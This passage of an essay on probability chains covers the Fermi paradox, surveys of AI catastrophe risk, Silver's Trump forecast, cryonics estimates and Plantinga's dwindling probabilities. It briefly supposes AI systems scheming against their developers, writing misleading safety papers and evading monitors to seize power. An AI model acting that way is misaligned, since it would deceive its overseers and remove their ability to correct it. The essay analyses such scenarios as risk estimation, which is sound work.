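The unevenness grows with the number of factors. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, a paper on how likely civilizations are to last, work out the case of N independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the paper each factor is the fraction of civilizations that survive one threat, and the product is the fraction that survive them all. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. For one such factor x, the quantity −ln x follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the sum of N of these follows a gamma distribution. Converting back gives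 the probability density of the product f:

|ln f|^(N−1) / (N−1)!

The mean of the product is 1/2^N, the same as if every factor were fixed at one half. For six factors, the mean is 1.6 percent, the median is about 0.35 percent, and the geometric mean is 0.25 percent. About 76 percent of the products are smaller than the mean, and the other 24 percent account for 84 percent of it.

*Dissolving AI Risk* explains the effect by saying that low and high draws do not cancel. Six factors of 0.6 multiply to about 5 percent. If the fifth factor is 0.1 instead, the product after five factors is 1.3 percent, and even a sixth factor of 1 cannot raise it. This explanation is right for the typical product but does not apply to the average. A factor that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1 averages 0.6, so a chain containing it has the same average product as one with a fixed 0.6.

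### The empty galaxy

The difference between a typical and an average product can matter a lot when the product is not a probability. In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where the extraterrestrials were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life at each one seems to imply many civilizations, yet nobody has detected any. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes largely from putting single numbers into the Drake equation as if astronomers knew them exactly.

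Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy case in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 stars with intelligent life, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. When they instead had a computer draw the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45 percent of the time.

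The expected number of inhabited stars is 100 in both calculations, because independent uncertainty about each factor doesn't change the average product. But in the random draws, a minority of very crowded galaxies, with up to 51,200 inhabited stars, raise the average. Half of the draws give fewer than about nine.

High draws cannot offset low ones in the probability that the galaxy is empty. If the expected number is N, that probability is about e^−N. It is 99 percent at N = 0.01 and practically zero at N = 100, so raising N further to 10,000 makes no noticeable difference. The single-number calculation used the average N to get the chance of an empty galaxy, when it should have computed the chance for each possible N and averaged the results.

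Sandberg and colleagues then turned to the Drake equation itself, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. Published estimates run from 0.0003 to 100 million. They randomly picked a published value for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100, but 30 percent of the results were below 1. They treated that share as the probability that humans are alone in the galaxy.

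They also built a model from their own view of the science, with a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32 and a 52 percent chance of a value below 1. Most of this is due to one factor, the rate at which life starts on suitable planets. Nobody knows that rate, and the model lets it vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even when they fixed every other factor at the most optimistic published value, the chance of a result below 1 was 41 percent. They conclude that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone, which is a weaker claim than saying that the galaxy is empty.

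### From the galaxy to AI risk

Bates applied the same random mixing to the AI survey. For each of the six premises, a program picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher. The essay's headline estimate, a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, is the geometric mean of the odds across these runs. The ordinary average of the products is about 9.7 percent.

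The choice mattered because the essay was a contest entry. The Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, had offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. Its estimate for this risk was 15 percent, and it had said that lowering it to 3 percent would change its plans considerably.

Several readers objected that the contest asked for fair betting odds, which call for the ordinary average. The spread of the runs supports their objection. If 5 percent of the runs have a risk of at least 50 percent, those runs alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, so fair odds cannot be as low as 1.6 percent.

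The comparison with the Fermi paradox also fails here because the product in the AI survey is already the probability of the catastrophe, while the product in the Drake equation is an expected number of civilizations, which must still be converted into the probability of an empty galaxy. The survey's product only needs to be averaged, and Sandberg and colleagues also use an ordinary average for the probability of an empty galaxy.

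Another difficulty is that the geometric mean of odds gives different answers before and after multiplying. The averages in the survey table are geometric means of odds, and they multiply to 18.7 percent. The result falls to 1.6 percent because Bates then takes the mean after multiplying instead of before. Bates presents this fall as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, but the respondents' disagreement was already present in the estimates behind the first figure. Ordinary averages would have shown no fall, because with independent draws they give about 9.7 percent either way.

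Geometric means are also very sensitive to answers near zero. A single answer of 0 would make the mean 0, whatever the other 41 people answered. Bates therefore changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent, and left the rest unchanged. Bates concedes that someone who answered 99.9 percent then counts as more certain than someone who answered 100 percent.

Bates checked the low-risk result using other inputs. With the experts' answers alone, and in a version based on estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35 to 40 percent of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, compared with about half in the main analysis. When Bates replaced the wide range of answers with tiny variations around Carlsmith's own estimates, the spread almost vanished. This confirms that the skew comes from disagreement about the inputs, but it doesn't help to decide which average to use.

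### Does the spread matter for decisions?

Bates accepted that the right average is debatable, but said the whole distribution matters more than any summary of it. If the risk is probably very low but possibly very high, a funder should prepare a plan for each case and spend much more on finding out which one is real. Giving up a large part of AI's economic benefits might be worthwhile if the risk is high, but would be a waste if it is low.

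In the discussion of the essay, Bates gave the example of a house that seems to have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. The houses he wired have a 50 percent chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1 percent chance. Planning for a 10 percent risk is wrong in either case, because an owner who finds out that he wired the house should replace the wiring or sell, and any other owner needs to do almost nothing.

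10 percent is still the fair betting price for a fire next year, provided that he wired about 18 percent of the houses. It is misleading over a longer period, because a steady 10 percent a year would mean an average wait of ten years for the first fire. The real average is 82 years, since most of the houses are safe. A year without a fire also lowers the next year's risk to about 6 percent, because it is evidence that somebody else did the wiring.

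The reply applies to the seven-premise example too. Suppose a $3 million safeguard would prevent a $100 million loss that happens if all seven premises are true. At 4.2 percent, the expected loss is $4.2 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. A reader who used the geometric mean would calculate an expected loss of $2.4 million and wrongly reject the safeguard. But a reader who could first learn whether the monitoring method works would skip the safeguard if the risk was 0.77 percent and buy it if the risk was 7.7 percent. That information is worth up to $1.1 million, which the reader could not work out from the 4.2 percent alone.

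This works because the monitoring method either succeeds or fails, and someone could find out which. The simulated runs in *Dissolving AI Risk* are harder to interpret. One run might combine an optimist's answer about building safe AI with a pessimist's answer about containing it, and that combination may not correspond to any fact we could discover. *Dissolving AI Risk* claims that we probably live in a low-risk world, but this assumes that disagreements among 42 people amount to a list of possible worlds. The advice to study the most disputed premise is sound without that assumption.

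### Pooling several people's forecasts

Combining several people's forecasts differs from averaging one person's doubts, because each person may know something the others don't. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. Ana has looked in the first box and Ben in the second, and both were empty. Each of them gives the third box a probability of 0.5. Anyone who knows what both of them saw can be certain that the prize is in the third box, but any average of 0.5 and 0.5 is still 0.5.

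When nobody can tell which forecasters have which information, there is a case for using the geometric mean of their odds. If new evidence multiplies every forecaster's odds by the same factor, it multiplies the geometric mean by that factor too. Suppose two forecasters give a claim 10 and 50 percent, which are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, and both then see evidence that triples the odds. They move to 25 and 75 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds also triples, from 1 to 3 up to 1 to 1. The ordinary average of their probabilities rises from 30 to 50 percent, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3.

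The geometric mean of odds was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary average on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the ordinary average. However, most of those questions were about nearer and more familiar events than an AI catastrophe.

If the forecasters start from rival assumptions, only one of which can be right, the ordinary average is appropriate again. Someone who thinks one of two experts is right, but can't tell which one, is in the same position as the person facing the two urns.

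The result for a chain also depends on whether each forecaster's probabilities are multiplied before pooling. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six premises 0.9 and another gives each 0.2. Their products are 53 percent and 0.006 percent, which average 27 percent. If a program instead picks one of the two forecasters at random for each premise, as in Bates's simulation, the average product is only 2.8 percent. Of the 64 possible selections, 62 mix answers from both forecasters and so give a product that neither of them believes.

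The survey respondents were not this consistent, but the same effect appears in their answers. When a reader raised the issue, Bates also multiplied each respondent's six answers and averaged the products.

| | Answers mixed across people | Each person's own six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | about 9.7% | about 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | about 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowers the ordinary average by almost half, and the choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or more. The fair betting probability is about 17.3 percent for someone who thinks one of the respondents is right but has no idea which.

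## Do people underrate the later premises?

To judge the fifth premise in a chain, a reader has to assume that the first four have come true and work out what else would be different. Critics of long chains say that most people fail to do this and so give the later premises probabilities that are too low.

### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 Donald Trump led the polls for the Republican presidential nomination. Nate Silver, a statistician known for accurate election forecasts, explained why he expected Trump to lose in a FiveThirtyEight article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the stages were "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame", and Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each. Six factors of 0.5 multiply to 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded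 to 2.

Trump won the nomination, and in May 2016 Silver published a long account of what had gone wrong. His main explanation, according to Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, was that the 2 percent had not come from a statistical model. The current nomination system dates only from 1972, and Silver thought there was too little data to build a model. Grindley, in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, quotes Silver's admission that his team were acting like pundits while "attaching numbers to our estimates", and that they were slow to change their minds. In early January 2016, after Trump had led the polls for months, Silver still gave him only a 12 or 13 percent chance.

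Silver also decided that he had read too much into history. Six or eight earlier candidates had looked somewhat like Trump, and all had lost. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after s successes in n tries, the probability that the next try succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). No successes in eight tries gives 10 percent, and none in six gives 12.5 percent. Silver's revised starting figure was 10 to 12 percent. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the neuroscientist and poll analyst Wang (2016) doubts the value of such a revision because Silver would probably not have published it if Trump had lost.

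### What one nomination can show

Events with a 2 percent probability happen one time in fifty, so Trump's victory does not prove that the 2 percent estimate was wrong. Silver made this point himself, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports, but still concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident.

Trump's win is still evidence, because it was six times as likely if the right figure was 12 percent as if it was 2 percent. Someone who had found the two figures equally credible should now be 86 percent confident in the higher one. But the same reasoning also favours anyone who had declared Trump certain to win, however poor their reasons. Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes many forecasts, enough to check whether the events they put at 2 percent happen about 2 percent of the time.

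The race in March 2016 is a better test of the six stages than the final result. Trump had passed the first four by then, and Silver's numbers for the other two multiply to a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets put his chances at about 74 percent. Someone could defend a low estimate in August 2015 and still be wrong about Trump's chances once he had passed four stages.

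This comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because the traders knew how comfortably Trump had passed the four stages, while a forecaster in August had to allow for the possibility that he would pass them only narrowly. But 25 percent would be right only if Trump was much more likely to pass the four stages narrowly than comfortably, and Silver gave no reason to expect that.

### Yudkowsky's three charges

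In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky used the March prices to argue against the whole method. He describes the fallacy as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone, and he thinks people who have learned to avoid it can be talked into doubting almost anything.

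Yudkowsky's main objection is that people multiply the wrong numbers, because they don't estimate each later probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won a string of states. Yudkowsky adds that knowing to make this assumption is not enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

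He also says that people forget alternative routes, so they count stages that the outcome doesn't need. He did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. But according to Arbital's version of the argument, Trump won so many delegates that there was no convention fight, and so no "Endgame". Dropping that stage would have doubled Silver's product to 3 percent.

The remaining objection is that people assign middling probabilities to everything, so a skeptic can push any product toward zero by adding stages. In March 2016, the market price was consistent with a 90 percent chance that Trump would win enough delegates and an 80 percent chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky says that without the market, both probabilities would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know that things people call 90 percent certain often fail to happen.

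One commenter replied that overconfidence is a much more common fault than underconfidence. But someone who is underconfident about each premise in a long chain will be overconfident that the argument fails, because the underestimates multiply.

Other critics focused on the link between the stages. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, argue that Silver treated the stages like coin tosses, although whatever helps a candidate win one stage also helps in the next, and winning itself brings momentum. They also point out that similar reasoning would give each of the 17 candidates a 2 percent chance, when one of them almost certainly had to win. This argument is weaker, because Silver could have answered that other candidates faced easier stages. But it does show that small changes to the stage probabilities matter, since raising the average from Silver's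 0.5 to 0.62 raises a candidate's overall chance from about 2 percent to 1 in 17, or about 6 percent.

The statistician Peter Bruce makes the same complaint about dependence in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, but notes that success at one stage can also reduce the odds of success at the next. For example, rivals might unite against an early winner.

### Supposing and learning

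Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether people react less to a supposition than to a fact by asking 60 Princeton undergraduates, in three groups of 20, about the 1992 presidential election. In the first group, the experimenter looked up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, showed the student the result, and asked how likely it was that Clinton had done the same in a second state. Students in the second group only supposed the result in the first state. The third group heard nothing about a first state.

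| Group | Average probability for the second state | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| No first result | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Asking students to suppose a result made almost no difference to their estimates, while telling them the result raised the estimates by 13 points. The two states had gone the same way in 60 percent of the pairs, so the estimates were slightly too high on average among students who learned the result and too low among those who supposed it. If someone makes an error of this size in a chain, assigning 0.53 to each of five later premises that should get 0.60, the product is 54 percent of its correct value.

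Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students lacked imagination. They ask readers to suppose that lions are roaming the neighborhood and predict what else they would believe.

Two further experiments used packs of cards, each card showing an animal and a color. Students who saw one half of a card estimated the other half more accurately than students who only supposed what the first half showed, but the average estimates in the two groups were nearly identical. These two experiments therefore support the general claim that people handle suppositions badly, but only the election experiment shows the downward bias that Yudkowsky describes. All three experiments used small groups of students, and none asked anyone to suppose four things at once, which is presumably harder.

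Economists have found similar results. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) reports that people treat a hypothetical signal as less informative than one they have received. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) discusses an experiment by Esponda and Vespa on committee voting. A member's vote matters only when the others are tied, so members should consider what a tie would imply about the others' information. Most did not, but they did much better when they saw the other votes first. In an experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, traders drew conclusions from an actual market price but not from a hypothetical one.

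People who update too little on the earlier premises underrate a later premise only if the earlier ones support it, and overrate it if the earlier ones count against it.

### One cause behind several premises

Premises can also support one another without any of them causing the next. Suppose an argument needs five steps, and the world is equally likely to be easy or hard. In an easy world each step succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and in a hard world with a probability of 0.3. Within either world the steps are independent. Someone who considers any one step by itself will correctly give it 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. Five factors of 0.6 multiply to 7.8 percent, but the right answer is

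0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.3^5 = 29.6%

Nearly all of that comes from the easy world, where all five steps succeed 59 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent in the hard world.

The multiplication rule gives the same answer with the right conditional probabilities. Out of 1,000 cases, 500 are easy and 500 are hard. The first step succeeds in 450 of the easy cases and 150 of the hard ones, so after one success the probability that the case is easy is 450 out of 600, or 0.75. The second step then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 0.75.

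| Step | Probability of an easy world, given the earlier successes | Probability that the step succeeds | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 | 29.6% |

Someone who sees the connection but raises each number only half as far as they should gets about 16 percent.

When premises are almost certain to be either all true or all false, as in their example of progress in robot bodies and in computer chips, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100 percent. This shortcut is safe only when the connection is nearly perfect. In the five-step example it would give 60 percent, twice the right answer, because each step can fail even in an easy world.

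A hidden cause can also make two steps less likely to succeed together than the product of their separate probabilities implies. If the steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 in one possible world, and 0.3 and 0.9 in another that is equally likely, each step has an overall probability of 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.36, but the probability that both steps succeed is only 0.27.

Silver's later stages become more probable if a hidden cause affects all six. Suppose Trump had the same unknown chance of passing each stage, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first stage still has a probability of one half. But each success suggests that he is a strong candidate, so the formula behind Silver's revised estimate gives the later stages probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. All six multiply to 1/7, or 14 percent, about nine times Silver's product. After four successes, the last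 two stages multiply to 71 percent, close to the market price. The match is partly luck, since nothing in politics makes every value equally likely.

Trump's strength was one hidden cause, and a theory about how parties work was another. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, Wang describes how analysts' commitment to "The Party Decides", the view that party insiders largely determine the nominee, made it hard for them to accept what the polls showed. If this view was a reason to expect Trump to fail at several stages, each success should have weakened the theory and raised his estimated chances at every later stage.

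The same mistake can make a danger look too small. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Suppose each paper has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if the errors are independent, but 20 percent if a single shared flaw would make them all misleading.

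### Shared outlooks in estimates of AI risk

Carlsmith's six-premise argument is open to the same problem, and he acknowledges that readers may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Reviewers of his report who gave one premise a higher probability mostly gave the others higher probabilities too. For instance, those who think it will be hard to give AI the aims its makers intend also tend to think that AI would succeed in taking over. They may expect sudden jumps in AI's abilities, which would make it harder to align and to contain.

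This is weak evidence because the correlations all come from the same few reviewers. The larger survey in *Dissolving AI Risk* shows a similar pattern. Respondents who gave high probabilities to some premises tended to give high probabilities to others, so mixing answers from different people lowered the average product.

These correlations are between people, and a single reader could hold a consistent outlook and multiply the probabilities without making a mistake. The correlations matter to a reader who is unsure which outlook is right. If the first three premises are true, the people who expected them were right three times, which is a reason to trust those people on the fourth. Trusting them is awkward, because the reader has to move toward conclusions whose reasons they may not understand or share. A skeptic asked to suppose that powerful AI exists and is hard to align will usually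 keep reasoning as a skeptic about everything else.

In Carlsmith's argument, neglecting the correlation between premises arguably causes more error than forgetting other routes to the conclusion. Most of the ways AI could seize power would make nearly all of the premises true, so the routes that bypass them may add little probability, whereas neglecting correlation affects every factor after the first. But how much the other routes add is a matter of judgment, and the answer will differ for other arguments.

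### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

In his post, Yudkowsky criticizes one other estimate, which he calls "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". It concerns the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. The blogger Jeff Kaufman made the estimate in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) to decide whether to sign up, at a cost of about $300 a year. He would have paid about $10,000 a year for guaranteed revival, so the chance of revival had to be at least 1 in 33 for him to sign up. He listed some 30 things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to the collapse of society, and gave each a probability.

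Kaufman (2016) replied within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He agreed that one has to multiply conditional probabilities and pointed to a footnote where he had said he was doing this. In the spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilties*, for example, a reader asks how the chance that one's own cryonics company fails can be 10 percent when the chance that all of them fail is 40 percent. Kaufman answers that each line's probability is conditional on none of the earlier disasters having happened, so the 10 percent covers only cases where at least one company survives.

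Kaufman assumed that people would come back as computer simulations. He also considered the alternative route of physical revival, but put its probability below 0.1 percent because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are toxic. As for middling numbers, he concedes that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He was not looking for reasons to say no, since he had hoped that cryonics would work and had fixed the 1 in 33 threshold before making the estimate.

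He accepts that it is very hard to imagine a long run of successes as vividly as if one had seen them, and calls this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He had tried to allow for this. For example, he thought a simulation was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a world that had got that far would have cheap, powerful computers.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought this did not go far enough. By Kaufman's numbers, a person had only about a 3 percent chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely. The industry's success corresponds to the easy world in the five-step example.

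In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman reports how six people, himself included, estimated the chance that cryonics would work by going through a list of 24 possible failures on a bus trip. Their estimates ranged from better than 1 in 2 to Kaufman's 1 in 1,500. His product would have to be 45 times larger to reach 1 in 33. He differed most from the others on whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. He gave a 95 percent chance that they do not, while the other answers ranged from 0 to 60 percent. If he had been certain that the methods were good enough, his result would have been 1 in 75. Better conditioning on the other 23 items could plausibly make up the rest of the difference.

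Kaufman's low number therefore depends heavily on a question of neuroscience. He had relied on a neuroscientist's online comment that freezing destroys the fine structure of synapses beyond possible repair. In the discussion under *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky answered that the neuroscientist had misunderstood what counts as death, which in his view depends on whether someone could in principle work out the original structure from what remains, even if nobody could repair the tissue. That argument is about a premise, and it could change Kaufman's mind. In the same comment, Yudkowsky dismissed the list as an "unpacking" trick and said he could make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures together and splitting up the ways to succeed. Another commenter suggested splitting up both the failures and the ways to succeed.

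The economist Robin Hanson's estimate, which Kaufman copied into the spreadsheet, is a better example of middling numbers. Hanson assigned 0.8 to each of nine steps and 0.5 to a tenth, which gives a chance of about 1 in 15. The survival of civilization and the quality of brain scanners seem very unlikely to have the same probability. If the right average for the nine steps were 0.9, the chance would be about 1 in 5.

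### When the label replaces an argument

Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the fractions who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison offers limited support, because a business can count its visitors and correct its numbers every week. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". Experiments on splitting questions into steps are better evidence than one person's memory, but the recollection still counts against the advice to give up the method. Arbital quotes a stronger form of that advice, which calls the method a "doomed methodology".

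Several commenters disliked the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it could refer either to splitting an event into stages or to the mistakes people make when they do. Splitting an event into stages cannot be a fallacy, because anyone who accepts every conditional probability in a chain has to accept their product too. A critic who thinks the product is too low must say which factor is too low. If the complaint is about the probability of the conclusion, they can instead describe a way the conclusion could be true without one of the premises.

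Silver's estimate fails this test at two stages. A 50 percent chance of losing at the convention made no sense once Trump had a majority of the delegates, and a candidate who had survived the winnowing had a better than even chance of collecting delegates. Yudkowsky's post doesn't name any factor in its case against Kaufman. The commenter who brought up a successful cryonics industry did name one, and gave a reason to expect most of the revival numbers to improve.

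The same criticism applies to people who expect an AI catastrophe when they argue from long lists. In one such argument, two dozen things will change between the time AI systems are weak enough to correct and the time they are too strong, and developers will not get them all right on the first try. If developers have a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, they have a 29 percent chance of getting all 24 right. To be 90 percent confident of all 24, someone would need to be about 99.6 percent confident of each, which sounds reckless.

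An optimist can answer that a similar list would have ruled out AI image generators, which had to learn hands, birds, color and composition. Those problems turned out to be closely related, so progress on one brought progress on the others. If the 24 changes are related in this way, the later successes deserve probabilities far above 0.95. But developers could improve image generators over many versions because a bad picture does little harm. The pessimist expects the first serious failure of a very powerful AI to leave no chance to try again, so the comparison supports the optimist only to the extent that developers can practice on weaker systems with similar problems.

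## What if the conclusion can come true without all the premises?

The conclusion of an argument may be more probable than the product of its premises' probabilities, because it might come true in some other way. In the seven-premise example, premise 3 is that AI makes science ten times faster, but AI systems could presumably take control from people without any such speed-up. If the argument doesn't need premise 3, leaving out its probability of 0.7 raises the product from 7.7 percent to 10.9 percent.

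That figure assumes that the later premises are just as likely without the speed-up, which may be wrong. When science moves more slowly, people have more time to notice what their AI systems are doing. Suppose premise 5, that people fail to detect and correct unintended aims, has a probability of only 0.3 in the futures without a speed-up. Those futures then add 2.0 percentage points instead of 3.3, and the total is 9.6 percent.

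A reader can also keep the chain and add a second route to the same conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way to take them back. No AI has to seize control, so the conclusion could still come true if premise 6 is false. They caution that handing over decisions is not enough by itself, since people might keep the power to reverse it. Suppose that if the chain fails, there is still a 5 percent chance that people lose control permanently, by this route or another. The chain has a 92.3 percent chance of failing, so this adds 4.6 percentage points and brings the total to 12.3 percent.

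The general formula is:

P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) × P(conclusion given all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion given some premise false)

If the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are, the second factor is 1. The last term can't be negative, so the probability of the conclusion is at least the product of the premises' probabilities.

A critic's product of generous estimates is therefore an upper bound on the conclusion's probability only if the conclusion needs every premise. It isn't a safe lower bound either, because generous estimates may be too high. Anyone who wants a lower bound has to use the lowest probabilities they find believable. With the low values from the earlier sensitivity test, the product for the seven premises is 0.02 percent, a lower bound that few people would dispute but that is too low to be useful.

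### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have argued over the same arithmetic. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga, himself a Christian, objected to attempts to establish the central doctrines of Christianity from historical evidence. Such an argument, he said, needs a chain of claims:

1. God exists.
2. God would make some kind of revelation to humankind.
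3. Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian doctrines.
4. Jesus rose from the dead.
5. By raising him, God endorsed his teachings.
6. Jesus founded a church that still exists, teaches these doctrines and is kept from error by God.

Plantinga gave each of these claims what he considered a generous probability, around 0.8 or 0.9, assuming the earlier claims were true. These probabilities multiply to 0.35, the same as six claims at 0.84 each. He concluded that probabilities "dwindle" along the chain, so history cannot make the doctrines probable enough for anyone to know them.

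The philosopher Richard Swinburne, one of Plantinga's targets, replies in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* that the doctrines could be true even if some of the six claims are false. For example, God might have endorsed the church's teaching without endorsing Jesus's own, even if the church's teaching was not a sensible extension of what Jesus taught. Plantinga had granted that the probability of the doctrines is "equal to or greater than" the product, but took the point no further. Swinburne is right about the mathematics, though he concedes that his example may not be very probable. To raise the probability of the doctrines from 0.35 to 0.5, they would need a 23 percent chance of being true when at least one of the six claims is false.

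He also says that if length alone were a reason for doubt, it would count against long arguments in history and science too. Suppose someone draws 90 of 100 widgets at random and finds that all 90 are red. Swinburne thinks 0.9 is a reasonable probability that all 100 are red. For that to be true, the remaining ten must all be red, so their ten conditional probabilities must average nearly 0.99. The formula behind Nate Silver's revised estimate of Donald Trump's chances gives almost the same answer. With that formula, the probability is 91/92 for the first of the ten, 92/93 for the next, and so on up to 100/101, and the product is 91/101, or 0.901. Here the conclusion includes every step, so it can't come true unless every step does. The probability stays high because each red widget makes the next one more likely to be red.

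Another reply is that evidence for a later premise can also raise the probability of the first. Timothy McGrew criticized Plantinga's argument in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). Plantinga answered in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and Timothy and Lydia McGrew responded in *On the historical argument* (2006). Lydia McGrew explains their objection in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018). Plantinga based the probability that God exists on general background knowledge and treated it as a ceiling on everything later in the chain. But historical testimony about the resurrection is also evidence that God exists, because a miracle requires someone to perform it, so the ceiling has to rise if the testimony is good.

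For illustration, suppose a person gives God's existence a probability of 50 percent on general grounds, and gives the resurrection a probability of 10 percent if God exists and zero if not. Before they consider any testimony, the resurrection has a probability of 5 percent. Now suppose the testimony is 1,000 times as likely if the resurrection happened as if it didn't. The odds on the resurrection rise from 1 to 19 to 1,000 to 19, a probability of 98 percent, which is almost twice the supposed ceiling of 50 percent. The same testimony raises the probability that God exists from 50 to 99 percent, so the multiplication rule still holds with the new numbers.

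This reply succeeds against Plantinga's ceiling. Swinburne similarly says that he introduced new historical evidence at each stage of his argument. But the reply doesn't show that the doctrines are probable. If the testimony were only twice as likely given the resurrection as without it, the person in the example would end up at a probability of 9.5 percent.

In 2009 the philosopher Thomas Crisp tried to restore an upper limit on the probability of the resurrection. According to Lydia McGrew, he argued that the existence of a god gives little reason to expect the particular evidence offered for the resurrection. Even if that evidence is twice as likely given a god as given none, a starting probability of 0.5 for God's existence rises only to 0.67, and the resurrection can't be more probable than that. McGrew answers that evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis that gave no reason to expect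 it. Her example is someone who has never heard of Croatia and receives an e-mail about philosophy from a stranger there. They had no reason to expect the e-mail even if Croatia existed, but it would be absurd for them to treat it as almost no evidence that there are Croatians.

The strength of the testimony remains in dispute. In *A Cumulative Case Resurrection of Jesus* (2009), McGrew and McGrew estimate that the testimony of each of thirteen male witnesses is 1,000 times as likely if the resurrection happened as if it did not, and multiply the thirteen factors to get 10^39. This treats the witnesses as independent. The McGrews argue that dependence between them might even strengthen the case. But if there is one chance in a million that a single cause would have produced all thirteen testimonies without a resurrection, the combined factor cannot be more than a million.

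The mistake about the ceiling is also easy to make in arguments about AI. If an AI system turns out to be good at evading its monitors, a reader should reconsider premise 4, on unintended aims, and also premise 2, on how capable AI will become. Every probability in a chain has to reflect all the evidence, including evidence that seems to belong to a later premise.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual method around. Instead of listing what has to happen for AI to destroy humanity, they list four ways in which humanity could survive:

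- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. The reader estimates the probability that each one fails, given that the earlier ones failed, and multiplies the four estimates. If each estimate is 50 percent, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. Bentham's Bulldog's list of five things that could prevent a catastrophe has the same structure.

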